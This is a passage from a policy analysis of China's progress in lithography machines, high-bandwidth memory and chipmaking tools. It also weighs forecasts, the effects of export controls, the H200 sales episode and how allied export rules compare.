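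None of the reports describes volume production of chips on these machines. ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) dates SMIC's first tests of the Yuliangsheng machine to September 2025. By September 2026, Huawei was testing it too, but engineers were still using it for simpler chips than the AI processors it is meant for. Reuters' source said the Aishengna machine was far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan cautioned that making a few machines is very different from making machines that can reliably process thousands of wafers, with good overlay (alignment between chip layers) and few stoppages.

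*Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) found no disclosed figures for the machines' speed or overlay. All About Industries reports a claim that they are comparable to the NXT:1950i, which ASML introduced in 2008. Such a machine could still print 28-nanometer chips with single exposures, and SMIC hopes to make 7-nanometer chips by repeated patterning. Making 5-nanometer chips might also be possible, but with a lower yield.

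New DUV machines usually need at least a year of adjustment before a fab can depend on them, according to TrendForce. Korean experts expect two to three years of tests. ANI's *China's DUV Tool Jolts Chip Industry, Yield Test Looms* (2026) reports their guess that the first yields will be 10 to 20 percent, while a profitable fab needs about 90 percent. The 90 percent threshold makes sense for ordinary chips in a competitive market, but a subsidized fab making AI chips could operate with much lower yields.

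### The parts China still imports

The lens is the most difficult imported part to secure. Yuliangsheng's machine uses projection lenses from Zeiss, the German company that makes ASML's optics, according to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. People who spoke to the *Financial Times* suggested that such lenses might be available secondhand in China. Secondhand lenses might be enough for a few machines, but they would be an unreliable source for building 20 a year.

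Some of the prototypes also use foreign light sources. Japan's Gigaphoton and ASML's Cymer dominate that market. ChinaTechNews reports that some critical parts come from Japan and that late deliveries from suppliers limited production in 2026. A fab also needs photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the pattern. Chinese companies supply less than 1 percent of the photoresist used in immersion DUV, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). China could therefore build its own machine and still need imports to run it.

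Huawei is funding Chinese replacements for foreign lithography parts. Its investment arm and a fund it backs have invested in Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, which makes precision optics. The investment arm also backs Beijing RSLaser, which has supplied light sources for SMEE's older lithography machines and reportedly supplies them for a new SMEE immersion machine. SMEE said in 2026 that customers had nearly finished validating the new machine.

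Huawei also coordinates the companies involved. Stanciuc reports that Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at Bernstein, told the *Financial Times* that Huawei has "a project management role" in China's DUV effort. This role may be as valuable as the money, because a fab loses wafers every time it tries out an unproven machine, and a toolmaker needs a powerful customer willing to accept those losses.

In November SMEE claimed that more than 90 percent of the key components in its chipmaking machines were Chinese (DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026)). The claim is hard to assess because it seems to cover several kinds of machine. Even a machine with 90 percent Chinese components depends on foreign companies if the other 10 percent includes the lens.

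### Five machines against 130

ASML expects to ship 130 immersion machines in 2026 and plans to raise capacity by 30 percent in 2027. That increase, 39 machines, is about twice the 20 that Aishengna hopes to build that year. ASML is unlikely to lose its customers outside China soon.

The comparison is much less reassuring for AI chips, because ASML's machines serve the entire chip industry and AI needs only a small share of the wafers. Suppose a Chinese machine exposes 100 wafers an hour and runs half the time. It would make 438,000 exposures a year. At 40 exposures per wafer, that is enough for about 11,000 finished wafers. If only 10 of the 60 AI dies on each wafer work, the machine would produce about 110,000 working dies a year. Twenty such machines could produce 2.2 million, roughly as many as Huawei reportedly got from TSMC.

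These assumptions may be generous for machines in their first years. Chinese fabs would also want some of the machines for making phone, car and memory chips, and each AI chip would need high-bandwidth memory. But a machine that no fab outside China would buy could still produce a militarily or economically important number of AI chips, if SMIC can get it to print the difficult layers at all.

### From EUV light to a working chip

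Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had finished a prototype EUV machine early that year. The team included former ASML engineers who had copied parts of the Dutch company's machines. According to TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'* (2025), the machine produced EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The team salvaged some parts from older machines and bought others secondhand through middlemen. The government's target for working chips is 2028, though 2030 is more realistic according to the report.

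Producing EUV light is a major achievement, but a lithography machine also needs enough of it to print wafers quickly. ASML's machines fire a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, turning the tin into a plasma that gives off EUV light. In the late 2010s ASML needed about 250 watts to print 125 wafers an hour. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex unveiled a light source that reaches 15 watts, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). If speed rises in proportion to power, that is enough for seven or eight wafers an hour. The source would also have to run steadily for months while tin debris dirtied the mirror next to it. Langdao's source is three to five years from mass production, and it is only one component of a lithography machine.

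The machine then has to carry the light to the wafer through a vacuum, using mirrors instead of lenses, because air and glass both absorb EUV light. Even a very good mirror reflects only about 70 percent of the light, so after 11 mirrors about 2 percent is left (0.7<sup>11</sup>). If each mirror reflected 65 percent instead, less than 1 percent would be left, and the machine would print at less than half the speed. The mirrors also have to be almost perfectly smooth or they blur the pattern. Only Zeiss makes good enough ones, and the Shenzhen team was having trouble copying them.

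After that, the machine has to move the wafer and the patterned mask at high speed in a vacuum and align them to within about a nanometer. The fab also needs nearly flawless masks, a suitable photoresist and ways to inspect both. Then SMIC would have to develop a manufacturing process for the machine, which means running thousands of wafers and finding out why most of the dies failed.

ASML's history gives some idea of how long China might need to develop commercial EUV machines. In September 2026, UBS analyst François-Xavier Bouvignies judged that China was at "a similar stage to ASML in 2004" (Tom's Hardware, *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*). The headline applies the remark to EUV, but Bouvignies seems to have meant lithography in general, and the date fits immersion DUV, since ASML was then just starting to ship immersion machines. Chipmakers began using ASML's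 EUV machines commercially in 2019, 15 years after that stage. At that pace, Chinese EUV machines would enter commercial use in 2041.

China could be faster than ASML was because it knows which design works and has hired people who helped build it. But ASML could buy each part from whichever company in the world made it best, and it depends on 5,100 suppliers. China has to find or create Chinese replacements for many of them.

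Technologies other than EUV can also draw fine lines. In 2025 officials in Hangzhou announced an electron-beam machine that could reportedly draw lines 8 nanometers wide. It draws the pattern on the wafer point by point, while an EUV machine projects a whole pattern at once. CSIS therefore considers it useful for research and making masks, but far too slow to make AI chips in volume.

### Memory

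Huawei's AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory. China's leading memory maker, CXMT, is three to four years behind the world's best, according to CEIAS, which counts both memory and lithography among the hardest bottlenecks in China's supply chain.

Futurum's *Escape Velocity* is more optimistic. The analyst firm says CXMT is shipping memory equivalent to HBM3E in 2026, two years after SK Hynix shipped that generation in volume, and plans the next generation for 2027. It also says CXMT's quarterly revenue rose from $160 million in early 2023 to $3.3 billion at the end of 2025.

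CXMT's revenue is mostly evidence that it has become good at selling memory, much of which is presumably the ordinary kind used in phones and computers. High-bandwidth memory is harder to make because the manufacturer has to thin the dies, make thousands of vertical connections through them, and stack them without breaking any. If adding each die succeeds 95 percent of the time, 66 percent of 8-layer stacks and 54 percent of 12-layer stacks work. CXMT could therefore ship samples of a generation of high-bandwidth memory long before it could make large quantities cheaply. Counterpoint Research's market share figures for the second quarter of 2026 still list no Chinese company among the sellers of high-bandwidth memory, so any shipments from CXMT were probably small.

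CEIAS's view implies that memory may limit Huawei's output even if SMIC's yield improves, while Futurum's implies that lithography will soon be the main obstacle. The most useful evidence would be a teardown showing whose memory is in a Huawei AI chip sold in large numbers.

### Where Chinese toolmakers are strongest

Chinese companies have done much better with the rest of a fab's equipment. AMEC, Naura and ACM Research have developed world-class tools for etching, deposition and cleaning, according to Tom's Hardware, and Chinese fabs use them in volume production. James reports that China's toolmakers now outsell the American company KLA in etching and deposition, though KLA mostly sells inspection tools.

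These tools are still difficult to build, but a Chinese company can improve them gradually. A fab can try a new Chinese etching machine on one undemanding step, keep its American machines for the rest, and use the Chinese machine for more steps as it improves. Lithography machines are harder to improve this way. They have to align each layer with all the others, so one weak component can spoil the whole chip, and they can't do much until the lens, light source and moving stages all work well.

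Repeated patterning gives the Chinese toolmakers extra business, since every round requires more deposition and etching. Export controls on deposition and etching tools therefore seem likely to do less damage than controls on lithography, although Chinese fabs still buy the best foreign tools when they can.

### How the forecasts have done

Forecasters disagree widely about Chinese lithography, partly because they predict different milestones. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (AI Futures Project with The Substrate, June 2026) uses ASML's history to predict commercial-scale Chinese immersion DUV in the mid-2030s and EUV in the late 2030s. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wants permission to sell more chips to China, expects advanced Chinese lithography by 2030 (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen Huang thinks China will develop its own advanced lithography chipmaking tools*).

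In September 2025, 38 people on the forecasting site Metaculus gave an 80 percent chance of "yes" to the question *Will a Chinese firm market an EUV photolithography machine before 2033?* (DerMannOhneEigenschaften, 2023). In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Korean experts doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within ten years.

| Milestone | Forecast | Source |
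|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV machines in mass production | 2028 to 2031 | UBS analyst |
| Immersion DUV at commercial scale | Mid-2030s | AI Futures Project |
| Working chips from an EUV machine | 2028 (official target) or 2030 | Reuters |
| An EUV machine on the market | 80 percent chance before 2033 | Metaculus |
| A viable EUV machine | After 2036 | Korean experts |
| EUV at commercial scale | Late 2030s | AI Futures Project |

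Some of these can be true together. A company could put an EUV machine on the market in 2032 that no fab could use profitably until 2038.

The July reports don't refute the AI Futures Project's month-old forecast, though some press coverage treated them as a humiliation for the project. The forecast was about commercial scale, and both five machines in testing and 20 are far from that. The reports would count strongly against the forecast if SMIC were making chips for sale on dozens of Chinese machines by about 2029 and ordering more. Meeting the target of 20 in 2027 would be an early sign of this. Missing it, or meeting it with machines that stay in testing, would support the forecast.

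The forecast could also mislead governments even if it is correct. China doesn't need to match ASML's scale or cost to make a few million AI dies a year, so officials who read "mid-2030s" as the date when China can replace ASML for its most important chips might be wrong by several years.

Past announcements give more reason to doubt the early dates than the late ones. In March 2025, DIGITIMES's *China's EUV breakthrough* relayed reports that Huawei's EUV system would begin trial production in the third quarter of that year and be ready for wider use in 2026. But in October 2026, Huawei's Richard Yu confirmed only that Chinese EUV machines were in development, and gave no date (WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026)). Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, told Jo that China had drawn attention with a DUV machine a few years earlier,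 but that no news of its use in mass production had followed.

Several groups in China benefit from exaggerating its progress. CSIS explains that local governments and companies announce breakthroughs to win recognition and money from Beijing. Ahn thinks the announcements may also be meant to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless. But secrecy can also hide progress. Neither Aishengna nor the Shenzhen team announced its work, which outsiders learned about from unnamed sources. In April 2025, ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV, when the Shenzhen prototype had apparently just been completed. The prototype doesn't prove him wrong, but China may again be further along than its public announcements suggest.

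### Could any other outside state follow?

No other outside state is likely to build an advanced chip industry without foreign help in the next ten years. China had large fabs, hundreds of ASML machines and a huge electronics industry before the controls tightened. American Affairs, a policy journal, describes about 2,000 companies in Huawei's chip supply network and around 30 organizations working on advanced lithography. China also has enough domestic customers to keep its fabs busy while they improve. CSIS reports an announced investment of $43 billion in EUV alone. Even so, China relies on German lenses and Japanese parts for its immersion machines.

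A rich country such as the United Arab Emirates could find the money, but it couldn't quickly assemble the engineers and suppliers. India has many chip designers but little experience in making advanced chips. According to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, middle powers in general are likely to struggle to make credible bids for technological independence.

The countries with the best chance of making advanced AI chips, such as Japan, South Korea and Germany, are already in the supply chain. None could make the chips entirely alone, but if one left the coalition and supplied China, it could help China much more than any newcomer could.

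Other states outside the coalition are more likely to buy from China than to try to make their own chips. China has few AI chips to spare for now. If that changes, it could sell chips, and later chipmaking tools, to countries that the coalition refuses to supply, and those countries would then depend on China instead of the United States.

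## Do restrictions slow a rival's chip industry or speed it up?

Restrictions have probably both slowed China's chip industry and sped it up. They have left China with fewer and slower AI chips than it would otherwise have had, but they have also pushed Chinese fabs to buy from Chinese toolmakers they used to avoid. Nobody can yet tell which effect will be larger in ten years. The record so far is a poor guide because China bought more foreign chipmaking tools after the 2022 controls than before them.

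### What to compare

Whether the controls have slowed China's chip industry or sped it up depends on how its progress since 2022 compares with the progress it would have made without them, which nobody can observe. Critics of the controls cite how far the industry has come since 2022, and supporters cite how far behind it still is. Neither fact is enough to show the controls' effect, because China would have made some progress anyway.

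The answer also depends on which part of the industry we mean, since Chinese toolmakers could learn faster while Chinese fabs made fewer chips. Suppose China can make 1 million AI dies a year. If it could buy any tool it wanted, its annual output would grow by 1 million dies each year. Without foreign tools, its output would grow by only 300,000 a year for six years, but then by 2 million a year because its toolmakers had improved so much without foreign competition.

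| Years from now | Yearly output if tools are on sale (millions of dies) | Yearly output if suppliers deny tools (millions of dies) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 7.0 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 10.0 | 8.8 |
| 12 | 13.0 | 14.8 |

With these invented numbers, denial keeps China's output lower for ten years and makes it higher after that. The policy would look like a success to someone who expects the next five years to decide the contest in AI, but not to someone planning for 2045. If China added only 1 million a year after the sixth year, its output would never catch up with what it would have been without denial. Much of the argument about whether restrictions backfire is about that later growth rate, which can't be observed yet.

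### Selling chips but not tools

Restricting China's access to chips gives Huawei more customers, but restricting its access to chipmaking tools makes it harder for SMIC to produce the chips Huawei sells.

| | Sell tools | Deny tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Sell chips** | Huawei has to compete with Nvidia, and its fabs can expand | Huawei has to compete with Nvidia, and its fabs struggle to expand |
| **Deny chips** | Huawei has guaranteed customers and can supply them | Huawei has guaranteed customers but can't supply them all |

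A government that wants to hold Huawei back does worst if it denies China advanced chips but sells it the tools to make them. American policy came close to this after 2022. Washington banned sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, but the five leading toolmakers sold China $38 billion of products and services in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022, according to a congressional committee cited in Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). Most advanced fabs in China couldn't legally buy American tools, and much of the equipment was for ordinary chips, but many tools can be used to make both ordinary and advanced chips.

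In theory, the opposite policy of selling chips and denying tools takes customers from Huawei without helping SMIC expand. The US government followed a version of this policy in 2026, when it licensed exports of Nvidia's H200 and kept its controls on tools. Jensen Huang's warning about giving Huawei a protected market supports selling chips, and the case for the MATCH Act supports denying tools.

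People who expect AI to advance quickly object to the chip sales, because China can use the chips right away. American Affairs objects instead to the controls on chipmaking tools. It argues that they protect Chinese toolmakers just as chip controls protect Huawei, and that only relaxing them would hold the toolmakers back. That may well be true, but Washington would have to equip China's chipmakers to slow its toolmakers, and ASML's similar argument has the same problem.

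The policy is also hard to defend to the companies and governments that bear the cost. American Affairs expected American toolmakers to ask why they had to give up sales of older equipment when Nvidia could sell a far more advanced product, and thought this probably puzzled the Dutch and Japanese governments too.

### Signs that the controls backfired

The best evidence that restrictions backfire is the change in what Chinese fabs buy. Most fabs preferred foreign tools when they could get them, rather than risk wafers on unproven machines. YMTC, which makes flash memory, lost access to American tools and servicing in 2022. It now relies on AMEC and Naura for work that American and Japanese machines used to do, and its third fab will reportedly use only Chinese tools. An industry insider told American Affairs that the switch to Chinese tools was the "largest unforced technology transfer in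 history." The journal calls YMTC and CXMT incubators for the toolmakers, which learn much more from machines in daily production than from those in a laboratory. By the end of 2024, AMEC had more than 5,000 etching chambers installed.

Even the threat of controls can push Chinese firms to replace American technology. In April 2018, Washington cut off ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecom equipment, from American chips. The next year, YMTC and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full time to remove American technology from YMTC's supply chain, although the company was not yet under significant US controls. The example comes from CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, by Gregory Allen, who rejects the simple version of the argument that controls backfire. Another CSIS paper, *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, accepts more of that argument and concludes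 that the American restrictions "turbocharged" China's efforts to do without American toolmakers.

State funding has grown as well. *Semiconductors*, a guide by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, reports that the national chip fund raised about €26 billion in 2019 and €44 billion in 2024. Subtracting these from its total of €87.5 billion since 2014 leaves about €18 billion for the first round. The fund therefore predates the controls but grew faster after them. In late 2025 Beijing added a venture fund for chips, AI and other advanced technology that could eventually mobilize up to $144 billion. Spending can lag behind these announcements, however. American Affairs reports that the 2024 round paid out slowly because officials had become cautious after corruption scandals.

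Huawei is the clearest case of a company that changed its strategy because of the controls. Until 2020 it could hire TSMC to make its chips, so it had little reason to care who made lithography machines in China. According to MERICS, Huawei has been the central force in the effort to develop Chinese chips since Washington sanctioned it in 2019, and it holds stakes in 97 companies through its investment arm. Li (2026), in *Huawei orchestrates China's DUV lithography push to cut reliance on ASML*, reports that it also connects lithography suppliers with SMIC and other chipmakers. American Affairs reports that Huawei is building its own fabs in Shenzhen and Dongguan.

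Some of Huawei's gains are other Chinese companies' losses, because it hires away their engineers and the government has pressed SMIC to give Huawei most of its advanced production. But without the American sanctions, a company with Huawei's money and engineers probably would not have taken up chipmaking.

### Signs that China would have done it anyway

China's government wanted its own chip industry long before 2018. A 2006 plan set a goal of self-sufficiency in semiconductors. A 2015 roadmap called for Chinese companies to supply half the tools for 90- to 32-nanometer chips before 2020, build immersion DUV machines before 2025 and build EUV machines before 2030. AMEC got money from the national chip fund in 2015, and Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021.

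China has mostly missed these deadlines for tools. Allen's paper for CSIS found that Chinese companies supplied only 9.6 percent of the chipmaking tools that customers in China bought in 2023, though Bernstein put the share at 15 percent. The first Chinese immersion DUV machine reached SMIC for testing in the summer of 2025, about three years after its original developer had planned to finish it. Missing the targets doesn't prove that the controls slowed China down, since the targets may have been unrealistic, but it makes it unlikely that the controls greatly sped up China's progress in lithography.

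Other industries suggest that open trade wouldn't have kept China dependent. The United States put no export controls on equipment for making solar cells, and China now dominates production of both cells and equipment. Tesla's Shanghai factory buys more than 95 percent of its parts locally, and its Chinese suppliers now also serve its competitors.

American Affairs replies that a solar company can manage with a slightly worse machine but a fab competing at the cutting edge can't, so Chinese fabs would have stayed with foreign tools if they had been allowed to. The main disagreement is that Allen thinks Beijing would have forced the change sooner or later, while American Affairs thinks the fabs would have resisted. Both could be right about different tools, because fabs had much less to lose by trying a Chinese cleaning machine than a Chinese lithography machine.

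Allen also looked at the research spending of China's eight largest publicly traded toolmakers. It grew extremely fast from 2015 on, but growth slowed somewhat after 2021. If the 2022 controls had set off a boom, growth should have sped up. Allen suggests that the earlier restrictions made China want its own tools while its toolmakers could still buy American parts and advice, and the 2022 rules took that help away. He admits that the data can't prove this. The data also leave out Huawei's tool subsidiaries and the lithography company SMEE, where a backfire would probably be largest.

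Stockpiling makes the effects of the controls harder to judge. Chinese fabs bought foreign tools early because they expected new rules every year. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, said that Chinese customers would probably buy less for a while because they still had so much equipment to absorb. Many of the tools were probably not yet installed. A fab with spare foreign machines has less need for Chinese ones, so stockpiling may have hidden some of the backfire. It also hid some of the damage, since the fabs still had the tools that the controls were supposed to deny them.

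The controls did more visible damage where the cutoff was more complete. Allen finds that American controls reversed China's progress in flash memory and smartphone chip design, at least for a time. The flash memory maker YMTC is evidence for both sides, because it lost ground when it was cut off from American tools and then helped Chinese toolmakers replace them.

### What economists have measured

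Most of the economic studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change among companies or products that a rule affects with the change among similar ones it doesn't.

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence that controls encourage innovation. In 2007 the United States restricted sales to China of goods with military uses. Officials had first listed 77 product categories but dropped 18 before the rule took effect. The researchers compared Chinese companies that had imported the restricted products with companies that had imported only the dropped ones.

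The restrictions cut imports of the controlled goods from all countries by 55 percent, so other foreign suppliers did not make up for the lost imports. The affected companies raised their research spending by 49 percent and their patent applications by 41 percent. Their Chinese suppliers filed more than four times as many patent applications related to the restricted products. That increase probably reflects a low starting point, because the share of suppliers filing any such patent rose by only 4.4 percentage points.

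These effects are large, but a patent doesn't show that anyone has built a working machine. The 2007 rule also covered many products that are much easier to copy than a lithography system. Officials had dropped products partly because China could get them elsewhere, so the two groups already differed somewhat.

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) uses financial records from 2012 to 2024 to measure what happened to 149 companies that Washington blacklisted by adding them to the Entity List. On average, listing reduced revenue by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and total assets by 36 percent, but did not significantly affect solvency. The researchers couldn't see whether a listed company had moved business to a new affiliate, which would make the losses look larger than they were. Unlisted Chinese competitors may also have picked up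 some of the sales. The study had enough data for only about one in eight of the Chinese companies on the list.

The results on innovation are mixed. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, found that listing raised companies' research intensity by about 17 percent in the following year but had little or even a negative effect on research output. Research intensity usually means research spending as a share of sales, so it can rise because sales fall. Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, found increases in research spending and patent applications among companies on China's stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022. Other work on the list has found fewer and lower-quality patents.

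All these studies can miss the effect that critics care about most. YMTC started replacing American technology in 2019, before it was a target. A study that used companies like YMTC as its unaffected comparison group would underestimate how much the controls encouraged innovation.

Trade data provide more direct evidence, and they suggest that the controls did not keep chipmaking tools out of China. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research service, uses monthly exports from the United States, the EU and five Asian economies between January 2017 and August 2024. It estimates that American controls cut US chip exports to China by 21 percent. It finds no significant effect on US exports of chipmaking tools, but tool exports from the other economies rose by 66 percent, or about $11 billion a year, including increases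 of 139 percent for the EU and 65 percent for Japan.

This is good evidence that the controls on tools leaked badly before 2025, but it doesn't show that American companies lost all those sales to foreign rivals. Customs data record where a machine ships from, not who owns the company that made it. CSIS found that the three biggest American toolmakers' sales in China were 1.6 times US tool exports to China in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024, because the companies shipped more from factories abroad. So some of the tools that Singapore exported were probably made by American companies.

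The effect on the suppliers' own research is just as uncertain. CEPA's *US-China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis* cites a New York Fed finding that export controls cut American suppliers' market value by $130 billion and reduced their profitability and employment. A fall in market value reflects what investors expect and doesn't mean a company has cut its research. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* reports that the recent controls had no effect on innovation. That fits Allen's finding that the three American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024.

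A complete break would cost much more. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025), a report for a Washington think tank that wants fewer controls, uses an economic model to estimate that American chip companies would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year. Companies in mainland China would gain only $9 billion of that, less than those in South Korea, the EU, Taiwan or Japan. In this model, the first companies to benefit are mostly in allied countries.

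### The H200 experiment

If the ban on Nvidia's chips gave Huawei its customers, lifting the ban should take some of them away. Washington tried this in December 2025, when President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. The Commerce Department began to consider license applications the next month. It approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The chips had to travel from Taiwan through the United States, which charged a 25 percent tariff on them.

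Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's H200 chips, but Beijing let in only a limited number. Several large internet companies got about 10,000 each. By early November, about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong without approval to enter the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so those chips had more than seven times the computing power of Huawei's data center at Horinger. They would have increased the total computing power available to China, as estimated by ChinaTalk, by more than a fifth.

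On November 17, Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, but had stopped shipping them. It gave no reason. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reports that the company also left Chinese data center revenue out of its forecast.

Selling to China can keep it dependent only if its government lets companies buy. Beijing left an enormous number of chips in storage during a shortage, which suggests that it very highly values protecting Huawei's market. It seems to have let in enough chips to help its leading AI companies but not enough to threaten Huawei. Regulators take a similar approach to chipmaking tools. Since late 2025 they have usually rejected plans for new fabs with less than 50 percent Chinese tools, but they make exceptions for advanced chips when no good Chinese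 tool is available.

Supporters of open sales can answer that Beijing learned this caution from Washington. The United States had banned Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, only months before it offered the H200, so a Chinese company that came to rely on American chips could expect to lose them again. That is plausible, but it means lifting the controls now won't undo the backfire. Allen goes further, arguing that no American policy could persuade China to stop trying to make its own tools.

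The experiment lasted less than a year and involved an older chip with a 25 percent tariff, so it provides little evidence about what would have happened if Washington had never restricted chips. But it is evidence against the hope that selling China a few older chips will slow Huawei down.

### Observations that would help settle it

Governments restricted different tools at different times, so comparing the tools is a better test than looking at China's overall progress. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* gives the dates for the first two groups in the table.

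| Tools | When the main restrictions began |
|---|---|
| EUV machines | 2019 |
| 11 types of American tools for advanced chips | October 2022 |
| Advanced Dutch lithography machines and 23 types of Japanese tools | 2023 |
| 24 more types under American rules | December 2024 |
| Most tools for older chips | Largely unrestricted |

If controls speed up Chinese toolmakers, their progress on each restricted type of tool should accelerate soon after the restriction, compared with types that foreigners could still sell. Comparing only the quality of the Chinese tools isn't enough, because Washington picked the 11 types in 2022 on the grounds that no other country made a substitute, so they were the hardest to copy. A better comparison would use machines just above and just below the legal threshold, much as Liu and colleagues used the products that officials had dropped from the 2007 list.

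The researchers would also have to count the machines in daily use and the chips those machines make. Market share would be misleading, because a ban on foreign machines raises Chinese companies' share even if they sell no more than before.

China's two big memory makers allow another comparison, because YMTC lost access to American tools in 2022 and CXMT didn't until January 2025. If YMTC's output and yields fell behind CXMT's in between and then recovered with Chinese tools, the time YMTC took to recover would be a rough measure of how long denial works. The comparison wouldn't be exact, because the companies make different kinds of memory. For AI chips, Huawei's order book would help show whether American sales take customers from Huawei. They do if the companies that received H200s bought fewer Ascend chips than similar companies that didn't.

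A cutoff of immersion DUV machines and servicing would be the most informative test, because China has no replacement in volume production. If SMIC's output of AI chips kept growing for three years after the cutoff, the case for denying tools would be much weaker. If output fell and Chinese machines couldn't make up the difference, the controls would have worked for at least that long, even if Chinese toolmakers had record sales.

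## Will the supplier countries keep the same rules?

The supplier countries will probably keep refusing to sell China EUV machines, but they are unlikely to keep identical rules on much else. The Netherlands and Japan adopted only part of the American controls of 2022, and did so late. By early December 2026 the Dutch government, with support from other EU countries, was campaigning against the MATCH Act, a bill that would extend American rules to allied toolmakers. Because ASML needs American parts, reluctant and uneven compliance is more likely than an open break with the United States, and it would leave gaps in the controls that China could use to buy equipment.

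### Why one willing seller is enough

Suppose countries A and B make interchangeable chipmaking tools, and an outside state will buy from either. Each earns $2 billion if both sell, while a country that sells alone earns $4 billion. Each also values keeping the tools from the outside state at $3 billion, but gets that benefit only if both withhold them.

| Payoffs in billions of dollars | B withholds | B sells |
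|---|---|---|
| **A withholds** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A sells** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

B does better by selling whether A withholds or sells. A faces the same choice, so both sell and get 2 each, although they could have had 3. A country that withholds alone does worst, because it loses the sales and the outside state gets the tools anyway.

Fear of the outcome, side payments and penalties can all change B's choice.

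| Change to the example | B's payoff if A withholds (withhold / sell) | B's payoff if A sells (withhold / sell) | B's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 / 4 | 0 / 2 | Sell |
| B values denial at 5 | 5 / 4 | 0 / 2 | Do what A does |
| B receives 1.5 for withholding | 4.5 / 4 | 1.5 / 2 | Do what A does |
| B pays a penalty of 1.5 for selling | 3 / 2.5 | 0 / 0.5 | Do what A does |
| B pays a penalty of 3 for selling | 3 / 1 | 0 / −1 | Withhold |

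In the middle three cases, B will withhold only if it trusts A to do the same. So even suppliers that fear the outcome need some way to check on each other. Whichever supplier cares more could fund a side payment. If A valued denial at 6, it could pay B 1.5 and still keep 4.5, which is more than it could earn by selling.

Suppliers also deal with each other year after year, so A could threaten to start selling if B does. If B sold anyway, it would gain 1 in the first year and lose 1 in every later year. This threat works better for chips than for tools, because a tool that B sells in the first year may run for more than ten years.

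The problem arises with most tools, but not with EUV machines, which only ASML sells. European and Japanese tool exports to China rose after October 2022, roughly as we would expect from the example when one supplier withholds first.

### How far the rules match

The Dutch and Japanese rules of 2023 require licenses for particular tools but do not include most of the other powers that the United States uses. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* describes the differences as they stood in early 2025.

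| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licenses for more advanced tools | From October 2022 | From September 2023 | From July 2023 |
| Blacklist of Chinese chip firms | Yes | No; would have to use sanctions law | No; its list covers weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
| Limits on citizens helping advanced Chinese fabs | Yes | No | No |
| Control over goods made abroad with its technology | Yes | No meaningful equivalent | No meaningful equivalent |

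Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, told the Senate in 2023 that Dutch and Japanese companies could still send China goods and services that their American competitors couldn't. The gap may be smaller in practice. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* reports that the Dutch and Japanese governments have taken significant and often discreet steps to stop their toolmakers from supplying and servicing advanced Chinese fabs, while trying to avoid retaliation.

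In 2023, both governments used existing laws to control items outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international forum for export controls, so the same paper can't be right that neither is able to do this. Its claim that joining a wider American system would take a lot of work in both parliaments is more plausible.

Companies can also easily get around licensing rules that don't apply abroad. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licenses to export certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, and Japanese firms legally moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries. A toolmaker can't move a lithography factory as easily, but it might move the production of simpler tools or spare parts.

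Delays in enforcing the rules did more damage in 2023 than the differences between them. Japan and the Netherlands both announced their plans in March, but Japan did not enforce its rules until July, and the Netherlands waited until September. Chinese companies used the time to stockpile. In June and July, China imported $5 billion of chipmaking tools, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

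The Dutch rules took effect about eleven months after the American ones, even though the two governments were negotiating. The MATCH Act as introduced would give allies only 150 days, or about five months, to adopt much broader rules that at least one of them opposes. The later House amendments would extend this to 240 days, which is still less time than the Dutch took.

### Why Wassenaar can't do it

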